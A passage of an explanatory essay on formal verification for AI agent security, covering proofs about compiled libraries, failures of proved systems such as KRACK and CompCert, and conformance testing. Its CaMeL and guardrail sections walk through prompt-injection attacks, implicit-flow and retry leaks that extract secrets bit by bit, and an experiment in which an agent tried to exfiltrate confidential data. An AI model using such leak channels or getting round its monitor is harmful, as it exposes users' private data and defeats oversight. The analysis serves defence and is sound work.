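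Even a low rate of translation errors matters when a policy is long. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of lending policies. If a language model mistranslated one rule in a hundred, a thousand rules would contain about ten errors. A solver would catch only the errors that conflicted with another rule or violated a stated requirement.

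Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past actions. This can capture sensible habits that nobody wrote down, but also bad ones. If an agent has been sending customer lists to a contractor for months, a rule based on its logs may permit that. Before accepting a change, a team can preview which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. This is a useful test of the translation, but it covers only the selected cases.

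### Proofs about compiled libraries

A correct policy gives little protection if an attacker can take over the monitor, the program that enforces it. Alice's assistant may open attachments with libraries that decode images or unpack compressed files. A memory error in one of these libraries could let a malicious file run the attacker's code, and if the monitor runs in the same process, that code could disable it.

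Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem that addresses such errors. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing, a kind of testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. A fuzz test already contains code that passes any string of bytes to the library. Claude turned these tests into theorems with the form

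$$\text{for every input } b \text{ with } |b| < 64\text{ MB}:\ \text{the program exits normally on } b.$$

Exiting normally means no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 fuzz tests. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). People still have to read the theorems, but not the proofs, because a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified them. Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (2025) that a language model can hallucinate freely when writing proofs, since the checker rejects anything invalid.

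Even with the size limit, the theorem covers an enormous number of inputs. The number of byte strings shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. But the theorem gives no assurance for longer inputs, and large inputs do cause failures. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists a bug that Claude found in an image decoder, which took about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory to trigger. A proof limited to inputs of 1 MB could have succeeded despite that bug. Alice can close this gap by having her assistant refuse attachments over the limit, provided it does so before the library opens the file.

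Bounded model checking sets a different kind of bound by looking for a violation within at most $k$ steps of a program's run. A check that follows ten passes of a loop can miss an error that appears only on the eleventh. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine this method with language models that propose what to check, and describe the results as verification within explicit bounds.

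The theorems of Anthropic and Theorem also cover only single-threaded programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, running in a mathematical description of Linux. Because the proofs are about machine code, a faulty compiler cannot introduce an error afterward. But the same library compiled for another processor family is a different program and needs its own proof. The theorems also do not require correct output, so a decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square could satisfy them.

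### When a proof is worth its cost

The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The trading firm Jane Street puts the effort at 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a day per line. The firm long considered such methods not worth the cost outside special cases. Comparing seL4 with Claude's 123 libraries somewhat overstates what Claude achieved, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing.

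Google DeepMind produced a proof about the encryption library in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that people and AI agents together checked the compiled library against a specification of what it should do. The proof took 1.2 million lines for the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million for the machine instructions. The agents referred about 1% of the code to people for review.

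It is easier to judge how much labour AI saves when the times compared are for the same task. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker, cites the computer scientist Ilya Sergey, who used Claude to verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, language models produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 textbook statements without help, and people spent about two days on six of the hardest. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of work. Nobody repeated either task without AI, so both savings depend on guesses about how long that would have taken.

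A proof is worth demanding if its cost $C$ is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$C < \Delta p \cdot L,$$

where $L$ is the loss from a failure and $\Delta p$ is how much the proof lowers the probability of one. At seL4's half a day per line, verifying the 1,500-line trusted core of Zheng and Yang's prototype would take 750 days, or more than three years of one person's work. Sergey's saving, if it carried over, would bring that down to eight or nine months. That might be reasonable for a monitor that guards payments for many customers, and extravagant for Alice. Solver checks on short policies are already so cheap that there is little excuse for skipping them. Google says its verifier catches subtle flaws in seconds.

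Lower proof costs affect only one side of the inequality. If most failures come from things the specification omits, $\Delta p$ is small, and even a free proof adds little security.

### Wrong and missing specifications

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to describe the system. They discuss how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it does not establish that the remaining code is correct.

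Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. Each bug broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. The model found eight when it had to infer the rules from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Supplying the rules made a large difference, though the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of a good specification, because the rule that a known bug breaks is also a strong hint about where to look.

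Language models can propose specifications as well as proofs, but a specification based on the code may treat a mistake as intended behavior. Sun and colleagues therefore also look at how the rest of the program uses each function. One example is a function that reads four bytes from memory. The language model first proposes that the function needs only a valid starting address. The solver finds a counterexample in which fewer than four readable bytes follow that address. The model then changes the requirement to four readable bytes, and the solver proves the function safe under it. Every caller inside the program must meet the new requirement, but code outside the program can still call the function with three bytes, and the proof does not cover that call.

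Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. If an engineer gives Google's verifier the assumptions that a port is above 1024 and below 80, no request meets them, so none can break the requirement. Any requirement then has a valid proof, including "every request is denied" and "every request is allowed". Engineers can check for this by having the solver look for a request that satisfies the assumptions, leaving out the requirement. Sun and colleagues guard against a similar problem by counting a successful run as inconclusive if the solver checked no conditions.

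## Proved systems that failed, and where the proofs stopped

When a system that was proved secure fails, either the proof is wrong or the system differs from what the proof describes. In the well-studied failures of conventional software, the theorems were nearly always true but left out something that led to the failure. Some recent theorems about agents have more serious problems. One is false as stated, and another assumes most of its conclusion.

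### The Wi-Fi handshake

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi router. It begins with a four-message handshake, from which both sides derive a fresh secret key. A second protocol, usually CCMP, then encrypts each packet using the key and a nonce, a number that starts from a fixed value and goes up by one with every packet.

Both parts had proofs. A 2005 analysis of the handshake proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. CCMP is provably secure as long as no nonce occurs twice with the same key. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke WPA2 without contradicting either result. Their attacker sits between the device and the router and passes messages along:

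1. The router sends message 3. The device installs the key, resets the nonce and replies with message 4.
2. The attacker holds back message 4, while the device starts sending encrypted packets.
3. The router, having received no reply, sends message 3 again, and the attacker lets it through.
4. The device installs the same key again. This resets the nonce, so the next packets reuse nonces from earlier ones.

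A key and a nonce together determine a string of bits $K$, which the device combines with the packet bit by bit. If two packets $P_1$ and $P_2$ share a nonce, they share $K$, and it cancels out:

$$(P_1 \oplus K) \oplus (P_2 \oplus K) = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

An attacker who can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a routine web request, can now read the second without learning the key.

In a shorter paper with the same title, Vanhoef explains that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The handshake theorem showed that the key is secret, and the encryption theorem assumed that no nonce repeats. Nobody had proved that the handshake never resets a nonce while a key is in use, so the two theorems, though true, did not imply that WPA2 keeps traffic confidential. Galois accordingly describes only portions of the protocol as verified in *Formal Methods and the KRACK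 Vulnerability*.

Closer conformance to the standard would not have prevented the attack. Windows and iOS escaped this version because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3, though a variant against a related handshake still worked on them. Linux and Android 6.0 fared worst. Their Wi-Fi software installed an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it. Windows would have failed a conformance test that many of the vulnerable devices would have passed.

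The repair took several attempts, and informal arguments about it were wrong more than once before a fuller proof settled the question. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 with informal arguments for them, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later they bypassed both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first formal model detailed enough to contain the attacks. The model covers key installation, retransmitted messages and a power-saving mode, and it drops the usual assumption of perfect encryption so that the attacker can exploit a repeated nonce. Without countermeasures, the attacks appear in the model. With some of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, the Tamarin prover, a tool for analysing protocols, established that the keys stay secret and the handshake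 authenticates both sides.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Proofs about running code should leave fewer gaps than proofs about a design, such as the Wi-Fi proofs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems whose code had been verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the programs while duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and causing spurious errors.

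| Where the bug was | Bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |

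In most of the 11 linking bugs, conformance failed because the real code did not match the description of the network or disk that the proofs relied on. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated old update could therefore overwrite a newer one, which is the kind of inconsistency the proof was supposed to exclude. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it asked for. The server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check names for them, the same mistake that allows SQL injection. The proved part of the server then handled both commands as if clients had sent them separately.

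One bug was in code generated from the proved source. When a server that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the lead server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The theorem was about the answers the servers give and did not cover memory use.

IronFleet's fault was in its specification, which did not require the server to filter out duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this filtering, and the altered program still passed verification, even though a counter built on it could add one twice for a single request. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not regard the filtering as part of the property they had promised, but users might reasonably have thought it was.

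None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, although the researchers specifically searched for bugs there. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature unproved implementations have many bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its linking code. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is strong. The bugs were in a few hundred lines where proved code meets unproved code, which testers can target.

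In a message to a system-safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is between formally verified systems and systems checked by other methods for the same money. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their study can't show that proof was the best use of the developers' time. It does show where the remaining bugs were, which is more useful to anyone deciding what to test.

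A proof about a design leaves more to go wrong. One of the protocols in the study, Raft, has a formal specification that many companies have implemented by hand. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in these implementations and argues that the code is only as reliable as the programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells testing, but it also says the implementations would have had far more bugs without a formal specification.

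### A compiler under random testing

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine instructions, with a machine-checked proof that the instructions match the source. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found a total of 325 bugs across the 11 compilers they tried, with bugs in every one.

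CompCert's bugs were of two main types. Six were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the proved part and was itself unproved at the time. In one, the compiler treated a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1 as false when it was always true. The proved part then correctly translated the wrong program. The other type came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert put −44,432 in a space for a 16-bit number, which can only go down to −32,768. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so the error didn't produce a faulty program.

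CompCert's developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. The testers then spent about six years of processor time on the development version and found no program that it translated wrongly. The optimising stages, where every other compiler had bugs, had none. The testers called this result striking in a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog. In a later run of a million random programs, the widely used compilers GCC and Clang also made no mistakes, but only with most of their optimisation turned off.

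An attempted proof exposed another fault. CompCert's original theorem covered complete programs, but programmers usually compile files separately and then link them. Researchers extending the theorem to cover linking found a two-file program that should have printed 0 but printed 2. They could not complete the proof as planned because one of the compiler's analyses was wrong for linked files. Random tests had missed the fault because Csmith's programs did not exercise that combination.

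*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes where CompCert could still produce wrong code despite its proof. These places include the formal models of C and of the processors, and the way the compiler calls outside algorithms. Testers could use a list like this for any proved system to decide where to look.

### CaMeL's results and its leaks

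CaMeL has no soundness theorem, so its failures cannot count as evidence against formal proof. They are useful as an example of a system that had only a careful design and good benchmark results to support its security.

CaMeL's planner, also called the privileged model, turns the user's request into a Python program that contains all the tool calls. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can only return values to that program. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. If Alice asks for a reply to an email that an attacker wrote, the attacker can influence what the quarantined model extracts from it, but should not be able to add a step to the program or send private data to a new recipient.

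*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL is substantially more secure on the AgentDojo benchmark than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or tool filtering, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the benchmark's attacks, and this demonstrates the value of "formal isolation". The word "formal" is too strong, because CaMeL's own developers, as Garby and colleagues note, called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

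Garby and colleagues describe two leaks. The first involves an assignment that the program skips. Suppose a program has two flags, $x$ and $y$, which are both true and public at the start. It follows three steps:

1. If the account balance is above a threshold, set $x$ to false.
2. If $x$ is true, set $y$ to false.
3. If $y$ is true, send an email to an outsider.

CaMeL raises a flag's label to secret when the program changes the flag because of a secret, but leaves the label as it was when the program skips the change.

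| | Balance above threshold | Balance below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | $x$ is false and secret | $x$ is true and public |
| After step 2 | $y$ is true and public | $y$ is false and public |
| Step 3 | Email goes out | No email |

In both columns $y$ is public, so the policy allows the email, and the outsider learns whether the balance is above the threshold. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. It affects any monitor that only follows the path a program takes, unless the monitor has an extra rule, such as LLMbda's rule of stopping the program.

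The second leak is outside the interpreter. When the policy blocks a call, the run ends, and ordinary Python code that CaMeL does not track starts another attempt. Whether the policy blocks the call can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit. Even LLMbda's theorem permits a leak that small, but an attacker with unrestricted retries can extract the whole secret bit by bit. As with the Wi-Fi handshake, the problem came from retry code that nobody had considered part of the security design.

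To use the first leak, an attacker would have to influence the program that the privileged model writes. Injected text is not supposed to reach that model, but sometimes it does, as with the error message that carried a restaurant review to it. The leaks are therefore less urgent for Alice than an open Fetch tool, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that CaMeL is secure whatever its language models do.

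The benchmarks had shown no sign of either leak, and in the banking reruns no attack got past CaMeL's policies. AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent carry out a harmful action in one go. None of them builds a chain of flags or counts how often the policy blocks a call, so the benchmark had almost no chance of finding these leaks, and its clean results were no evidence that the leaks were absent. An attempt at a proof would have been much more likely to find them, because a noninterference proof must cover the case where one run changes a variable and the other skips the change.

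### A theorem that fails on its own definition

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out to prove that a skill stays within its permissions. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, and its manifest declares a set $D$ of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. A gate refuses any tool call outside $D$. Metere defines the property to prove, capability containment, as

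$$\Pi(\tau) \subseteq D,$$

where $\tau$ is the trace of a session and $\Pi(\tau)$ is the set of all capabilities that appear in it. The trace includes every call that the language model requests, and the definition explicitly counts the denied ones.

Suppose a skill may only search the web, and an injected instruction makes the language model request a payment. The gate denies the request, so no money moves. But the request is still in the trace, so $\Pi(\tau)$ contains "pay" while $D$ contains only "search", and containment fails. Metere assumes an adversarial language model that may request anything, so this session is always possible. The main theorem, that a skill which passes three checks has containment in every session the runtime admits, is therefore false as stated.

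The proof goes wrong when Metere concludes that no forbidden capability appears in the trace because no forbidden call reaches a tool. The trace also includes what the language model requests, which a gate cannot control. Saying that the runtime "admits" only sessions without forbidden requests would rescue the theorem, but it would then no longer cover sessions in which somebody attacks the agent. A better repair is to count only the calls and effects that actually take place. The gate then handles the language model's calls, and a separate analysis has to handle whatever the skill's scripts do.

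The repaired property still allows leaks through permitted tools. If Alice's assistant may use Inbox and Fetch, its permissions allow a fetch with her account number in the address. Metere argues that the gate limits leakage to $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits per call, which would be about 1.6 bits for Alice's two tools, but that formula measures only the choice of tool. A call also carries arguments, and a single web address can hold all 27 or so bits of the account number.

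The premises about the software are also problematic. For the scripts, the theorem requires an analyser that may raise false alarms but never misses an effect. The published code instead searches for text patterns, and a pattern for the name of Python's file-deletion function will not match a script that assembles the name from two pieces while it runs. The code correctly treats some indirect constructs, such as *eval*, as capable of anything, but this protects only against the constructs on its list.

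Another check is meant to search all sessions of up to about 100 calls for a change that the audit log does not record. In the paper's worked example a solver, Z3, does this in seconds. The published code has no solver by default and goes through the possible sequences one at a time. With the example's three capabilities, plus one symbol for everything outside them, there are

$$4^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$$

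sequences of 100 calls. Metere's own estimate of what such a search can manage stops at sequences of eight.

All 53 of the project's unit tests pass. They confirm that the code does what its programmer intended, including rejecting forbidden calls, but they would pass whether or not the theorem was true. Users could install other analysers and solvers, as Metere suggests, but these would not fix the definition. The error matters in practice because a skill with the top rating no longer needs human approval for the irreversible actions in its manifest, so a company that trusted the theorem would be removing a safeguard.

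### A guarantee that rests on translation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, make a more careful claim. Their agent must express each action as a structured record, for instance a transfer with an amount. Fixed code translates the record $j$ into a formula $[\![j]\!]$, and a solver combines it with the current state $s$ and the safety rules $\Phi$. The action goes ahead if

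$$s \land [\![j]\!] \land \Phi \ \text{ is satisfiable},$$

that is, if the three can all be true together.

One of their examples is a daily limit of 500 on transfers. An attacker may try to get around it by splitting a payment of 600 into three transfers of 200. The first two bring the total to 400. The third would bring it to 600, which contradicts the limit, so the solver finds no solution and the system blocks the transfer.

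The theorem is that every state the agent can reach satisfies the rules. The proof goes step by step. If the solver blocks an action, the state doesn't change, so it remains safe. If the solver allows the action, the new state is safe by an assumption called structured intent fidelity. Wu and colleagues give reasons for this assumption but never state it exactly. Its use in the proof shows that it means the real action does what the formula describes and has no side effects that the formula omits.

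The theorem assumes that each action's formula correctly describes what the action does, which is most of what a user would want proved. Suppose Alice's assistant asks to show her a message, and the solver approves because the formula for "show a message" involves no network traffic. If the message contains an image from the attacker's server, with her account number in the image's address, displaying it leaks the number, much as in the Copilot attack. The leak doesn't violate the theorem, because the assumption was false.

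The query given to the solver makes the proof depend even more on the translation. A verifier like Google's would check that $s \land [\![j]\!] \land \neg\Phi$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that no violation is possible. Wu and colleagues check only whether some safe outcome exists. The two checks agree if the formula fixes every relevant value. But if the record says "pay the attached invoice" without an amount, their solver can find a safe solution with an invoice of 100, and the system would approve the payment even though the real invoice is for 900. Their system takes its values from a strict format, which should exclude this example, but the proof depends on the format excluding every similar case.

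Even the transfer example has an unstated premise. The proof assumes that the day's total never falls, but the written rules don't require amounts to be positive. In the formal model, a transfer of −500 would bring a total of 500 back to zero, and the full limit could then be used again. A real payment system would probably reject a negative transfer, and the record format may too, but someone would need to check that at least one of them does.

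In the experiments, the guardrail classified every transfer sequence correctly with five language models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A simpler access-control system, which judged each transfer on its own, scored 50% with four of the five, and a language model acting as judge scored between 43% and 100%. In a second test, an agent built on Kimi k2.5 read a confidential file and spent the remaining rounds trying to get the data out, but a rule barred any session that had read such a file from switching to the public network. These results show that the solver enforces the rules it has, including rules that cover several steps together. The experiments do not test the assumption of fidelity, because the attacks were attempts to break rules the researchers had already written. Wu and colleagues call the experiments illustrations of the mechanism. They also acknowledge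 that the verifier shows only that the agent breaks no listed rule, and that an attacker can exploit any missing rule.

### Old objections and their answers

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. Proofs about programs, they said, are long and dull, so nobody would read them and they would never earn that trust.

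De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right about human readers, since no one will read the 180 million lines that Claude wrote about open-source libraries. But a proof checker does process them, and experts can examine the checker. A checker would also have rejected the faulty step in Metere's proof. It cannot determine whether a theorem is worth having, so the 1979 objection still applies there. People found the gap in IronFleet's specification by reading it and trying it out. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also observed that the requirements for a program start out informal, so the step to a formal statement cannot itself be a formal proof. Wu and colleagues' assumption of fidelity concerns exactly that step. Lipton's attitude to verified software seems to have softened since, as a post on his blog quotes the CompCert findings under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

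The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that algorithms are abstract and can be reasoned about by proof, but a running program is a physical process whose behavior can only be learned by observation. Verification researchers protested angrily that he had misrepresented their claims, but he was right on the logical point, as CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC illustrates. A proof shows only that the program has a property if the machine behaves like the formal model. This is still valuable because it reduces how much has to be checked by observation. The proofs of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar let testers concentrate on a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code. Without those proofs, the protocols would have needed testing too.

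Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected to the word "proof" in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007). A typical theorem in cryptography shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some hard mathematical problem. They preferred to call this a reductionist argument, since it depends on the problem being hard and on a particular definition of an attack. They also pointed to proofs that were wrong, such as the 1994 security proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Many people relied on that proof before Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001. Other researchers then repaired it for the most important case. Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that misreadings of theorems are no reason to give up rigorous definitions and proofs.

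Both sides have a point that applies to agents. Wu and colleagues use "provably secure" in their title, which suggests more than their theorem delivers. Their abstract describes the result better, as a conditional foundation under explicit assumptions. Yet trying to state things exactly made the weak points visible. A reader can find the hole in Metere's theorem in an afternoon because the definition is written in symbols. Describing a filter as "robust against injection" gives the reader nothing as definite to check.

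These cases give little reason to distrust proof as a method. In the Wi-Fi, Verdi and CompCert failures, the theorems covered less than people had assumed. The proofs themselves failed in Metere's theorem and the original OAEP argument, which people had checked by hand or not at all. Machine checking can also fail, as the three bugs in verification tools show, but it fails far less often than the code around it.

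Herley's 2016 argument about security claims is harder to answer. He points out that no observation can show a defence to be unnecessary, because if nobody attacks a system after its owner removes a filter, the attack may still come tomorrow. New attacks therefore lead people to add defences, and no observation ever justifies removing one. He is right about observation, but a soundness proof can show that a certain set of measures is enough, given its assumptions, and that any other measure is therefore unnecessary for that purpose. Cremers and colleagues did this for the Wi-Fi patches. Dongol's fence theorem does it for Alice, who doesn't need a filter for suspicious wording to keep her account number from leaking through Fetch. The theorem's assumptions can also be refuted by a single fetch that bypasses the monitor, whereas no observation can refute the claim that a filter is necessary.

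## Testing whether an implementation conforms to its formal model

In a conformance test, a tester gives the same inputs to the running code and its formal model and compares their behavior. This checks the second step in the argument for a proved system, that the implementation conforms to the formal model. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in proved systems were failures of that step.

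If an implementation behaves differently from its formal model in a test, the error could be in either one. Agreement supports the claim that the implementation conforms to the model, but adds nothing to the security proof. For example, IronFleet's specification did not require servers to filter out duplicate requests, so code that executed a request twice would have passed a test against it.

### Trying every case

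Suppose a company builds a monitor like Alice's for an assistant with ten tools. The monitor stores the set of tools that are still available, which gives it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. In each state, eleven things can happen. The assistant can request one of the ten tools, or it can read something untrusted, after which the monitor withdraws every tool that can send data out. There are therefore

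$$1{,}024 \times 11 = 11{,}264$$

cases. For each one, a test program loads the state, triggers the event, and compares the monitor's answer and its new state with those of the formal model. At a thousand cases per second, this takes about eleven seconds.

If all the cases match, the monitor conforms in runs of any length. The code and the formal model start in the same state, and each matching step leaves them in the same state, so they never diverge.

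The number of cases slightly more than doubles with each extra tool. Twenty tools produce 22 million cases, which take six hours to test, and thirty produce 33 billion, which take more than a year.

The argument fails if the code has hidden state, meaning that it keeps information besides the stored set. Suppose the programmer also counts untrusted reads in a single byte. After each read, the code withdraws the sending tools if the count is above zero and restores them if it is zero. A byte holds only the values 0 to 255, so the 256th untrusted read returns the count to zero and the code restores the sending tools. If the test program restarts the monitor for every case, the count never exceeds one, and all 11,264 cases match despite the bug.

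### When the tester sees only the answers

A tester often cannot set a system's state directly and can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) proved that a finite set of tests can still establish that two machines behave identically on every input sequence, if the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states.

Alice's monitor shows how this works. As far as Fetch is concerned it has two states, open and fenced. Write $r$ for reading an email and $f$ for requesting Fetch. Three test sequences are enough:

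| Sequence | Correct answers to the Fetch requests |
|---|---|
| $f\,f$ | allow, allow |
| $r\,f\,f$ | deny, deny |
| $r\,r\,f$ | deny |

Suppose the code gives these answers and has at most two states. It allows Fetch at the start and denies it after an email, so it must have exactly two states, one for each answer. After an allowed request it allows the next one, so it is still in the first state. After a denied request or a second email it denies Fetch, so it is still in the second state. These answers determine where every event leads from each state, so the code agrees with the formal model on sequences of any length.

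Trying each event once in each state would not have been enough. The sequence $f\,r\,r\,f$ does that, and the correct answers are allow, then deny. A faulty monitor that lifts the fence after denying one request gives the same answers. The sequence $r\,f\,f$ exposes the fault, as would an injection that made the assistant retry the denied request. Chow calls such mistakes transfer errors, because the machine responds correctly but moves to the wrong state, and shows that several common standards of test coverage miss them.

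Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a modern statement of the method, which they also extend to machines that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. If the code may have up to $k$ more states than the formal model, the test suite is

$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

$C$ contains a sequence leading to each state, $\Sigma^{\le k+1}$ contains all sequences of up to $k+1$ events, and $W$ contains sequences that distinguish the states. The dots mean joining one sequence from each set. For Alice's monitor, $C$ consists of the empty sequence and $r$, and $W$ needs only $f$. With $k = 0$, this gives the three tests in the table after the tester drops any that are the beginning of a longer one.

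Each extra state that the tester allows for doubles the number of tests, from 3 to 6 to 12. In general, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), each extra state multiplies the bound on the number of tests by the number of possible inputs. If the byte counter controlled Alice's fence, the code would have 256 states, 254 more than the formal model, and the suite would contain $3 \times 2^{254}$ tests, or about $10^{77}$. Anyone who had read the code could have immediately written one of those tests, which is 256 emails followed by a request for Fetch.

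*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that testers who cannot look inside a system usually have no sensible way to put a small bound on its number of states. Real hardware is finite, but Peleska (2008) notes that the bound this sets is far too large to be useful in practice. Chow assumed that no hidden counters affect the order of operations, and left the estimate of the number of states to human judgement. A programmer can justify that estimate for a monitor of a few dozen lines by reading the code, but nobody could do so for a whole agent.

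### Random inputs for Amazon's Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. Its engine receives a request, a set of policies, and data about users and resources, and answers allow or deny. There are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the engine, a formal model of about 1,700 lines in Lean and the production code, about 15,700 lines of Rust. The model includes the validator, which checks policies for type errors before use. Amazon proved, for example, that in the model a matching rule that forbids a request always overrides the rules that permit it.

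The Lean version also runs as a program, so testers can give the same random inputs to it and the Rust version and compare the answers. This is called differential random testing. Amazon runs each of its tests for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. Some components, such as the parser that reads the text of a policy, have no formal model, so the testers check properties of the Rust code directly. For instance, they check that printing a policy and reading it back produces the same policy.

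| How the bugs came to light | Bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted proofs about the Lean version | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparison of Lean and Rust | 10 | Rust accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
| Tests of properties of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter deleted some comments |
| Other means, after the random tests had missed them | at least 8 | Rust implemented the operator *in* incorrectly |

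The proofs and the tests examined different things, so the counts of 4 and 21 do not show that testing works better than proof. The proofs concerned the Lean version, while over half of the bugs that testing found came from checks other than the comparison. Random tests also missed the bug that could keep the validator from ever finishing, because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. A programmer found that bug while trying to prove that the validator always stops.

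Some of the mismatches came from mistakes in the formal model. The Lean version wrongly rejected "::", a valid IPv6 address. In another case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and either answer was defensible. Amazon removed the length feature because it was likely to confuse users.

The bug in the *in* operator is the most worrying for security, because *in* determines whether a user belongs to a group. One of the example policies forbids interns from creating lists. If the Rust code misjudges who is an intern, the theorem that forbidding rules override permitting ones is still true, but an intern may be able to create a list anyway. Disselkoen and colleagues say testing missed the bug because the input generator never produced a case that triggered it.

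Generating good inputs took a lot of work. If a computer generates policies, users and requests separately, most policies refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error-handling code. The testers therefore generated a description of the data first, then everything else to fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in these policies were just "true" or "false". A later generator reduced this to 9.7%. The earlier one could already reach every line of the code, so measuring line coverage had not revealed the problem. Three million independent inputs without a mismatch put the mismatch rate below one in a million by the zero-failure bound, but only for inputs from the same generator.

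Garby and colleagues avoid having to compare an implementation with a separate model by running the interpreter they proved theorems about. Disselkoen and colleagues considered and rejected the same approach for Cedar because few programmers know Lean and failures in the C code generated from Lean would be hard to trace.

### Recorded runs of a Microsoft system

Cedar's engine has one correct answer for each input, but many systems can run correctly in more than one way, because messages between servers can arrive late, in a different order or not at all. A conformance test for such a system has to check whether the actual run is one of those the formal model allows.

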